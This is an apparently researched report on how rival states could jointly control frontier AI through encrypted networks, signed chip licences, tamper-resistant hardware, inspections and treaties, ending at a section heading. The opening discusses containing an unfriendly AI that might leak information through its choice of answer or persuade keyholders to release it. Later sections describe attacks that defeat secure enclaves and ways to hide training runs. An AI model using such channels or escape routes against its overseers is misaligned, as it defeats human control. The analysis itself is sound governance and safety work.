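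The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the checking program was the unrealistic part. He doubted that anyone would learn to verify an AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence before learning to build a friendly one directly. Christiano replied that the AI could supply its own proof, which is usually much easier to check than to find. But he agreed that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine."

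He also proposed less ambitious uses, such as solving problems that have only one correct answer, which a program can check. People could see the answer only if it passed, so the AI would have no room to influence them by its choice. When several answers are acceptable, the AI can send information through its choice. For example, an AI that picks one of 1,024 valid designs sends 10 bits. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) takes up the same problem by imagining a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter.

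Andrew Trask, of the non-profit OpenMined, made a related proposal in a 2017 essay on homomorphically encrypted deep learning. He wanted to let an AI become extremely intelligent while a human with a key controlled how that intelligence was used. In his design, the network trains with encrypted weights and produces encrypted predictions. A thief who copied the network would get nothing useful, and the network could not act on the world through predictions that nobody could read. The human could decrypt the whole network or, more cautiously, one prediction at a time.

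Trask's essay demonstrated this with a toy network and one keyholder. He later gave more attention to shared ownership. An O'Reilly conference listing describes a talk in which he covered "multiowner governed" AI and demonstrated training with both the data and the model encrypted.

Both proposals face the same objection. An encrypted AI is useless until someone decrypts an answer, and a sufficiently clever answer might persuade its reader to release the AI or build something harmful. Requiring several keyholders to decrypt each answer would prevent one reckless person from doing so alone, but the keyholders might not recognise a dangerous answer. Christiano's filter would need to screen answers before anyone read them, so it would also have to run in encrypted form, which would require more computation. Rivals would also have to agree in advance on exactly what the filter should let through.

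## Can chips refuse to run until every party has signed?

Training a frontier model on encrypted or split numbers would take a lifetime or more, so rivals who want joint control over training would have to lock the chips instead. The chips would work on readable numbers at nearly full speed, but only while they held a current licence signed by all the keyholders. Much of the technology is ordinary. Many chips already check a signature on their firmware, the built-in software that controls them, before they start. A joint lock would also check that two rival governments had approved a particular training run.

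### A licensed run from start to finish

Suppose that A and B agree to train a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips in A's territory. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The procedure below combines features of several published designs, none of which includes all of it:

1. A's engineers write a job description. It contains hashes of the training program, its settings and its data, the serial numbers of the 20,000 chips, a cap on operations, a licence number and an expiry date.
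2. B's experts examine the program and compute the hashes themselves, so they know that the description refers to the files they examined.
3. A and B produce a 2-of-2 threshold signature on the description.
4. Each chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built in. It also checks that its own serial number is on the list, that the program it has loaded has the right hash, and that it has not used this licence before.
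5. If everything matches, the chip adds one week's allowance, about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, and starts work. The allowance falls as it computes.
6. Before the week ends, A and B sign a renewal. If either declines, the allowances reach zero and the chips stop.

Weekly renewals let either side stop the run, which needs 13 licences in total. If B stops signing after the fifth, A is left with a model that has had 39 percent of its training. A partly trained model could still be valuable, so the approved program would also have to encrypt every saved copy of the weights under the keyholders' joint key.

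Shorter licences would give B tighter control, but a brief network failure could then halt the run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests making licences valid for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

A chip must also reject licences it has already used, or A could reuse the first week's licence forever. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that does this by numbering the licences. Each licence is a small file that names one chip and grants it an allowance, for example 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than any it has used before, and records that number in memory the owner cannot rewrite, such as microscopic fuses. Petrie thinks existing chips might have only tens or hundreds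 of unused fuse bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly renewals.

If the allowance counts operations, an idle chip keeps it, so A could save a week's worth to use after B stops signing. Counting clock cycles mostly avoids this, since they pass whenever the chip is switched on. But A could still collect several licences and keep them unused. Petrie suggests issuing new ones only after the chips have attested that they used the old ones. An expiry date would be simpler, but it requires a clock that A cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says its proposed lock would need a reliable clock to enforce time-dependent rules.

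### Changing the firmware

The quickest way to add a lock is to change the firmware of existing chips. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could have the lock within a year. Based on Nvidia's documentation, the H100 appeared to have the essential features already, including a signature check on firmware and protection against reinstalling an older version. The new firmware could require a group of regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence.

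The weakness of this approach is that the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware. Anyone with the manufacturer's key could sign a version without the lock, so the manufacturer would in effect be a keyholder not named in the agreement.

Petrie's firmware halts a chip that has no licence. According to Ansari, RAND's version of offline licensing instead cuts the chip to 1 percent of its performance. At that speed, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years. But a state with a million unlicensed chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000 licensed ones, if it could divide its work among them.

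RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, a product that let customers pay to activate features already built into their processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel is discontinuing it, and that the project's public code repository was archived in November 2025. This is weak evidence against licensing as a technique, because Intel On Demand had to appeal to customers, whereas a joint lock would be a condition of a treaty or a sale.

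### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design builds the lock into the circuits of new chips. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", each controlling a small but essential function, such as sending a data packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. A block without permission stops performing that function, and the chip's calculations fail.

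Each block gets permission separately:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the keyholders.
3. The keyholders sign a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation.

The nonce prevents A from reusing old licences and removes the need for fuses. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, the chance that a new nonce matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

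The circuit that checks signatures takes up most of the block. Petrie estimates that it needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors, while a random number generator needs about 70. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors a block may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. Doubling the figure would still use only 1 percent of the chip's transistors, so the objection seems to matter more for design effort than for space.

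The chip has so many blocks so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. This holds for attacks on individual blocks, but a design flaw shared by all the blocks, or a stolen signing key, would defeat them all at once. He therefore recommends mixing several designs in one chip and requiring several parties to cooperate in using the key.

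Signing at scale is harder for several parties than for a single regulator. The 20,000-chip run would have 200 million blocks, each needing a signature on its own nonce at every renewal and after any power failure, so computers would have to sign automatically once officials had approved the week's work. The keyholders could also use a hash tree to cover many nonces with one signature, but this would require more circuitry in each block.

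Petrie's blocks use ECDSA, a standard signature type that is harder to produce jointly than the Schnorr signatures FROST makes. The ECDSA formula divides by a secret random number, so the signers can't just add up their contributions. This is another reason for two rivals to sign separately. Each block would then check both signatures with the same circuit, which would take twice as long, and would need to store a second public key.

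The nonces also have to leave the building. At 16 bytes each, they total 160 kilobytes per chip and 3.2 gigabytes for the whole run. If the parties had limited outgoing data to 100 kilobits a second to protect the weights, sending one round of nonces would take three days. Petrie gives a lower figure of about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip, which would cover several hundred blocks. Encrypted weights look just like random numbers, so the traffic could conceal stolen data, a risk that also worries Petrie.

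The main limitation for joint control is that these blocks check only whether a chip may run, not what it runs. Petrie leaves job-specific licences and multi-party approval for future work.

### A processor that watches the chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could in principle check the job too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. Since all instructions and data pass through this processor, it could compare the program with the signed hash, count operations and encrypt the weights before sending them out. Both processors would sit inside an enclosure that wipes their secret keys if someone tampers with it and, optionally, blows fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

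The parties could program the guarantee processor to require several states' approval for large training runs and let smaller jobs run without approval. They could change these rules later through firmware updates signed by an agreed group of states. The processor would block the AI chip if it had not installed an update recently, for example in the past three months. A state whose signature was required for every update could therefore shut down every chip within three months by refusing to sign, which would give it a slow stop key.

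This flexible design relies on one processor to keep up with all the data entering and leaving a very fast chip, and Ansari finds no published work on how much this would slow the chip down. The processor is also a single point of failure, so an attacker would have to defeat only it rather than thousands of off-switches. An early version might adapt the network card in each server to guard all of the server's chips. With eight chips to a server, the example run would need 2,500 of these cards.

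| | New firmware | Embedded off-switches | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lock is | Software on existing chips | Thousands of circuits in each new chip | Separate processor in a sealed enclosure |
| What happens without a licence | Chip halts, or runs at 1 percent | Essential circuits stop working | Depends on the agreed rules |
| Can a licence specify one job? | Not in the published design | Future work | Yes, in principle |
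| Main weakness | The manufacturer can replace the firmware | Blocks don't check the job | One processor must handle and protect everything |

The off-switches and the guarantee processor would work well together, because the processor could determine whether a job was permitted and the off-switches would make the AI chip harder to use after it was removed from its enclosure. Ansari instead suggests using today's performance counters for domestic regulation and guarantee processors for verification between states. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but they were meant for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so he considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

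### Is the signed job the one that runs?

A valid signature proves that A and B approved a job description. B also needs evidence that A's 20,000 chips ran the job as described, and that A was not using other chips for something else.

Attestation provides part of this evidence by showing B which program each chip has loaded. But a program can behave differently on different data, and some programs read further instructions from a file. The approved hashes therefore have to cover every input that could change the result, including the random numbers that determine the order of the training data.

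B could also check the training itself by replaying parts of it. Ansari describes proof-of-learning, a method developed by Jia and colleagues in which the developer regularly saves the weights and records the data used between saves. An inspector starts from one saved copy, repeats the training with the recorded data and checks that the result matches the next copy. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea for regulators. In his version, the chips' firmware hashes the weights during training and stores the hashes or sends them to a server the inspectors trust, so that the developer cannot make up a different training history afterwards.

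If A saves the weights every hour, the 90-day run has 2,160 segments. Suppose A secretly departs from the agreed training in 5 percent of them, and B replays 60 segments chosen at random. The chance of catching A is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But if A needs to depart in only one segment, perhaps to train in a hidden behaviour, the chance falls below 3 percent.

To replay 60 segments, the inspectors would also need a neutral cluster that both sides trusted with the weights. With 2,000 chips of the same type, the replay would take 25 days. The inspectors would have to tolerate small differences in the results, because the same training can produce slightly different numbers when the calculations happen in a different order. A could try to hide changes within that tolerance. Ansari reports that current methods are not provably secure and that nobody has a version suitable for frontier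 training.

Neither attestation nor replay rules out a second, undeclared run. To rule one out, B needs an account of all the chip time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes meters that would produce signed counts of each chip's activity. B could add up the counts and subtract the operations that the approved jobs should have used.

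The accounts would have to be precise. Three percent of the example run is 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the figure Ansari gives for training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022. Real clusters lose time to broken chips, restarts and repeated work, so a gap of a few percent might have an innocent cause. Inspectors would need an explanation for most of that gap, and a registry of chips to be sure they were reading all the meters.

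Measurements such as power use and network traffic could also help. According to Ansari, software can use them to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy. But those results come from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

### Scaling up to a cluster

These checks become harder when thousands of chips work on one job. O'Gara and colleagues point out that each component of a cluster has information only about its own surroundings. A server can identify the chips and network cards it contains, and a switch can identify the devices plugged into it, but neither can show B the layout of the whole cluster. Management software has that information, but the operator controls that software.

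They describe two ways to restrict which chips can work together. Chips could leave the factory in fixed groups, with fast communication only between chips in the same group. Or each chip could have a cryptographic identity and refuse to exchange data with more than an approved number of others, and a regulator could change that limit. Fixed groups are simpler, but chips in large clusters break often enough that someone has to be able to replace them. The chip list in a signed job description has the same problem. A and B could approve a few hundred spare chips in advance, though this would give A some extra capacity that B would have to watch.

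Limits of this kind are also vulnerable to a few compromised devices. During training, chips exchange averaged corrections to the weights. If A tampered with just a handful of chips, those chips could pass the corrections between two groups that were supposed to be separate. New training methods that communicate less make this easier. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained across distant sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Licences are less vulnerable to this, because every chip needs one wherever it is.

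Sealed hardware would solve some of these problems if it covered the whole cluster. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reported that the sealed modes on GPUs did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support such jobs. The H100 had dedicated circuits to encrypt data travelling between the GPU and the rest of the server. O'Gara and colleagues thought Nvidia would probably have to add similar circuits for NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs.

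Encrypting those links would keep data secret as it moved between chips, and chips could refuse to share keys with any device not on the approved list. That would be a large step towards a sealed cluster. Someone would still have to combine the statements from all 20,000 chips into a reliable account of one training run, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to do this as an open question.

### How long it might take

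Ansari rates off-switches, on-chip metering, flexHEG verification and proof-of-training as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. As of April 2026, nobody had fabricated Petrie's off-switches or a flexHEG, or tested either against physical attacks. Ansari rates joint signing as "speculative". That seems harsh for the signing itself, which is probably the easiest part to build, but fair for the whole system, because a joint signature is useless without chips that enforce it.

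The usual estimate of development time comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the American security think tank CNAS. It estimates that leading firms could harden the necessary hardware in 18 months to 4 years. According to Ansari, the study behind this estimate allows another 4 years for the chips to become widespread enough. If firms started at the beginning of 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

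Ansari worries that this could be too late. Governments can require locks in new chips only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all the advanced ones. He expects that leverage to weaken by roughly 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or roughly 2036 in an optimistic one.

Old chips without locks are a further problem. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would make up only about 4 percent of the total after 4 years. But as long as the old chips worked, their owners could use them to repeat any training run that was possible when the first locked chip went on sale. A lock introduced gradually can therefore control access to the next generation of models much better than access to the present one.

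CNAS recommends that governments use weaker versions before the final one is ready. Firmware licences could come first, followed by chips that show when someone has tampered with them. Those chips would be good enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. Rivals could try this on a small shared cluster, where a failure would reveal flaws in the procedure without giving either side a decisive advantage.

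### Decisions for the keyholders

Delay looks like the least serious of the design questions that Ansari lists as open. Computers can produce and check a threshold signature in seconds, so most of the delay would come from people reviewing the job. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, keeping 20,000 chips waiting would cost about $1 million a day. That is a good reason to finish the review before the chips are ready, but it is small compared with the cost of a frontier run.

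Key management is harder because Petrie's design permanently wires the public key into the chip. This prevents A from substituting its own key, but it also means the parties can't replace a lost or stolen key. If they lost the key, the chips would stop permanently. They could limit the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips and by keeping encrypted backups in several places.

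If the public key is permanent, former members who kept enough old shares could also keep signing licences for as long as the chips last. A flexHEG could accept a new public key through a firmware update, but whoever can approve such updates could then replace the keyholders.

If licences expire, a signatory's silence has the same effect as a refusal unless the parties build in an exception. If the key were permanently wired into the chips, the parties would have to agree on the original signatories before the factory made the chips, possibly years before anyone proposed a training run for them to approve.

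## Why would a rival trust a lock it did not build or does not hold?

Sealed hardware separates three roles, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. In cloud computing, a company such as Microsoft runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. If rivals A and B share a system and A runs the chips on its own territory, B would worry that A will break the lock. A might worry about the chips' manufacturer. If the manufacturer answers to B's government, the lock could contain a hidden back door that lets B read A's work or switch off A's machines.

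### Cheap attacks on sealed hardware

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the sealed modes of server processors. All three require physical access to the machine because they use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. The interposer for one attack, Battering RAM, cost less than 50 euros and defeated protections from both Intel and AMD, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. WireTap, which defeated Intel's SGX protection, needed about $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025).

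The third attack, TEE.fail, is the most worrying because it works on newer servers. The Hacker News reports that it cost under $1,000 and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections, in some cases from fully updated machines. These included keys that machines use to sign attestations. The researchers showed that a thief could use them to get around Nvidia's protections too, and run AI work without any sealed hardware. They had no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

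A stolen attestation key could defeat joint control of weights. B releases its part of the decryption only after checking a signed statement from A's chip. With the stolen key, A could sign that statement on an ordinary computer, receive B's part and read the weights. A would need to succeed only once, and B's records would show a normal session.

The manufacturers did not treat the attacks as flaws they had to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the two earlier attacks. Intel had responded to those by pointing to a feature of newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM, and by advising customers to learn how well the machines they rely on are physically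 protected. That advice is little help to B if A guards the machines.

Some sealed chips may be harder to defeat than these results suggest. The researchers tapped server processors whose memory sits on separate modules, and they got around Nvidia's protections indirectly. An H100's main memory is in the same package as its processor, which makes it much harder to tap. The tamper-detecting enclosures proposed for joint control should be even harder to defeat, but nobody has published tests of one.

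### Why Ansari would settle for evidence of tampering

Ansari argues that designers shouldn't aim for a chip that no state can break into. He divides attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid licence costs would mostly look for software weaknesses, and existing defences can largely handle such attacks. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage. States have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire its circuits with an ion beam.

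A state could probably defeat almost any individual chip this way, but the work is slow. If a laboratory had ten machines and each took a day per chip, modifying the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would take about five and a half years. Ansari therefore wants locks that cost the first two tiers more to break than to comply with, and that leave evidence when a state breaks them. Inspectors could find the evidence by cutting open sample chips or comparing a site's chips with a registry. He compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which cannot physically stop a state from diverting nuclear material but tries to detect the diversion.

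This approach suits training runs much better than weights, because a frontier run needs thousands of chips, while stealing a model may require compromising only one device. A state that diverts uranium also still has to build a bomb, which gives other states some time to respond, whereas a state that steals weights could start using them the same day.

The 2025 attacks also show that physical attacks aren't always slow or visible. KU Leuven says that someone with access to a server's motherboard could use Battering RAM without leaving any trace. At $1,000 each, interposers for all 2,500 servers in the example would cost $2.5 million, less than three days of computing time at the price assumed earlier. Ansari's approach therefore needs better enclosures than today's servers have, even though they don't need to be completely secure.

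### Back doors and the H20 dispute

Testing a finished chip can't rule out a back door. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives a secret 128-bit number. A tester who tried a billion numbers a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10²² chance of finding it. A buyer would have to examine the design and then check that the factory had followed it. Even then, a manufacturer that controls the firmware could add a back door later.

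In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It did not publish evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

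Nvidia denied the allegation. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that Nvidia's chips have no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and shouldn't, because hackers could exploit them too. The denial may well be true, but China had no independent way to confirm it. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would also apply to many of the locks that joint control needs.

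Reber cited the Clipper chip as a warning. This American encryption device from the 1990s had a built-in back door that let officials read private data. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) uses the same example but argues that well-designed security features don't need a back door. It recommends exempting chips with such features from new export restrictions.

The main American proposal at the time of the H20 dispute was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, it would have required advanced chips to have, before export, a way of verifying their location. The White House's AI Action Plan that July also recommended exploring location checks.

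A typical location check measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

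A location check alone can't stop a chip from working, but China has reason to worry that remote shutdown could come next. Ansari describes proposals for chips that shut down if they can't prove where they are. The country that controlled such a system would have great power over every country that bought the chips, and Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. A joint lock would be fairer because China would also hold a key, but only if no one could bypass the keys.

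Recent American policy has focused on who can get chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence.

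### A lock with two builders

In *Part III*, the last in a series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rivals could come to trust the same hardware. They first suggest using open designs that anyone can inspect. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, are open-source projects for the small security circuits that check a chip's firmware. Governments could pay for more thorough reviews than such projects can usually afford.

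Openness might not satisfy a sufficiently suspicious state, because an expert can hide a weakness in a design that everyone can read. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, that people suspected the National Security Agency of weakening. The suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG proved well founded. But the agency's unexplained changes to the internal tables of DES actually strengthened it against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. This did not become public for well over a decade, so even an honest designer that keeps its reasons secret can remain under suspicion for a long time.

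Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. They think this would be especially useful for the enclosure, because physical defences are harder to verify mathematically than software or circuits.

If the rivals can't work together that closely, each bloc could build its own security processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs didn't match. Suppose A's engineers hide a flaw in their processor so that it approves any job containing a secret code. B's processor would reject the job, and the mismatch would stop the chip. A third country could trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as it believed the two would not collude.

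Something still has to compare the outputs, and an attacker could target that instead. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each built by a different bloc. They expect the duplication to be affordable if it raises the overhead from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost.

The proposal leaves the technical details for later work, and some of them look awkward. For instance, the processors couldn't each generate their own random numbers, because their outputs wouldn't match. Either bloc could also build its processor to give a wrong answer on command, which would stop the chip and look like an ordinary fault. Requiring the outputs to match therefore keeps a bloc from secretly permitting an operation, but it could still secretly block one. Secret blocking matters less if both rivals already have a veto, although an open veto shows who used it.

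In another version, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other's chips. This gives bloc B a strong incentive to make enclosures that bloc A can't open. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend having B build the security processor for A's chips, because B could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict them.

### Checking what the factory made

Even if a rival trusts the design, the factory could secretly make something else. Aarne and Petrie suggest that representatives of each bloc watch production, that someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor, and that inspectors examine a random sample of finished devices much more thoroughly. The inspectors would try to provoke unexpected behaviour, trigger the tamper response and photograph the circuits in detail.

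If inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices and n devices have been altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie give the example of sampling 1 device in 1,000 when 1,000 have been altered. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of sampling at least one is about 63 percent.

| Altered devices | Chance of sampling at least one |
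|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered device they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 percent to 39 percent.

Random testing would therefore probably expose an attempt to alter enough chips for a large secret training run. It would do little against someone who needed only a few altered chips to steal a model. To have a 95 percent chance of sampling at least one of ten altered chips, inspectors would need to examine about 26 percent of all chips. For a cluster of 20,000 chips worth $30,000 each, that would cost around $155 million if the examination destroyed the chips.

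Aarne and Petrie would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur couldn't arrange to buy the altered batch. This helps, but if 1,000 of a million chips were altered, a buyer of 20,000 would still receive 20 of them on average. Those 20 couldn't train a frontier model on their own, but one might be enough to extract a model trained on the whole cluster.

### Computing outside the lock

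B also has to consider chips that never had the lock. A state could make such chips in secret and use them without its rival's key, as it could with the chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from the registry.

The lock would have to cover China's own chips as well as American exports. Ansari finds that estimates of China's progress vary widely. One source describes its manufacturing as generations behind in important areas, while another reports domestic chips approaching the performance of recent Western designs. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply, and that it was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying that American controls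 work, but even on his account China will depend less on American chips as its own improve.

This is a problem for an American-designed lock, since Chinese factories would have no reason to install it. But it might make a two-bloc design easier, because China could build its own half. The security processor is much simpler than an AI chip and probably wouldn't need the most advanced factories.

A state could also try to hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. He also describes a RAND calculation in which the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM could be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. The political scientist Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is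 "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

Mueller's conclusion looks too strong for the largest runs. A state that split the 20,000 chips in the example into groups of 16 would need 1,250 sites, each with electricity, staff and network connections that a rival's spies might notice. But a state that could train a dangerous model with far fewer chips would have a much better chance of hiding them.

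### A treaty that relies on inspectors

Rivals could begin with human inspectors instead of waiting for chips they both trust. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned about extinction from AI, takes this approach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with the two countries as the first members of its executive council. Its rules for training would depend on the amount of computation:

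- Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be prohibited.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval, and its authorities would monitor them.
- Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

Inspectors would initially have continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The United States and China could also verify compliance independently, so neither would have to rely entirely on the coalition's staff.

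The approval rule works like a start key, but a chip doesn't have to enforce it. This avoids most of the problems with back doors, and inspections could start with existing hardware. Ansari rates physical inspection "currently deployable", his highest grade, and joint signing speculative. But inspectors may learn secrets, can't watch everything, and have to leave if the host government expels them, though an expulsion would at least warn the other side. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms for chips later so that the coalition could permit more uses with fewer inspections.

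The 16-chip limit leaves a gap because sites that each stay within it could work together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, 16 chips would pass 10²² operations in about 18 days and reach 10²⁴ in about five years. Fifty such sites could together reach 10²⁴ in about 36 days if they lost no time to slow connections. At Scher and colleagues' price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for all 50 sites would cost about $25 million.

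The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than let rivals build it together. It would prohibit training runs the size of those behind some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It would also restrict research that might make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

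### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an arms control agreement in order to cheat. They say American companies would obey because courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that its own companies did not. They add that China is behind in important areas, so it would benefit from slowing the leader down. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents.

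They also call AI arms control a "category error", because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell what AI is for. The same model can draft a legal document and then help with a phishing campaign, with no visible change in any inventory. The article discloses that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which is a reason to check the section's facts but doesn't make the argument wrong.

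The objection about cheating is strongest against agreements that depend on promises or national courts. A joint lock is supposed to work even if a party wants to cheat, and it would apply equally to American and Chinese chips. But China would have to allow close inspection of its factories, and if it refused, Dodge and Hochberg's argument would apply in full.

The "category error" argument is a good reason to doubt that a lock could distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. It is less persuasive against controlling chips, which can be counted. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access, and they admit that current enforcement is leaky. Smuggling would be a problem for both a treaty and an export ban.

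Their alternative also has a limited lifespan. They cite estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues which found that overly strict export controls can speed up innovation in the rival country.

The history of arms control is mixed. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify the destruction. But the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a prohibited missile. The treaty shows that adversaries can accept intrusive inspections, but also that a successful agreement may not last.

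### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started talking about AI, but about much more modest measures. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on 21 September. Days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a general name for AI. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

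Before travelling to Shenzhen for another Trump–Xi meeting in November, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel to report serious incidents. Shared testing practices would help future keyholders, who would need to agree on which tests a model must pass before they sign. None of the aims involves shared control of chips or models.

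The main reported result of the 19 November meeting was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a similar but more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

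VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The agreement also has no published means of verification, so each side is relying on the other's word. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, but Trump has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

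## What happens when a keyholder refuses, disappears or cheats?

A keyholder can damage a joint arrangement without breaking the cryptography, simply by not replying. If it goes silent before a joint computation finishes, nobody gets the result. It can also wait until it can read the result but the others can't, then go silent and keep the benefit for itself. Two parties who communicate only by messages can't completely prevent this.

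### Leaving with the answer

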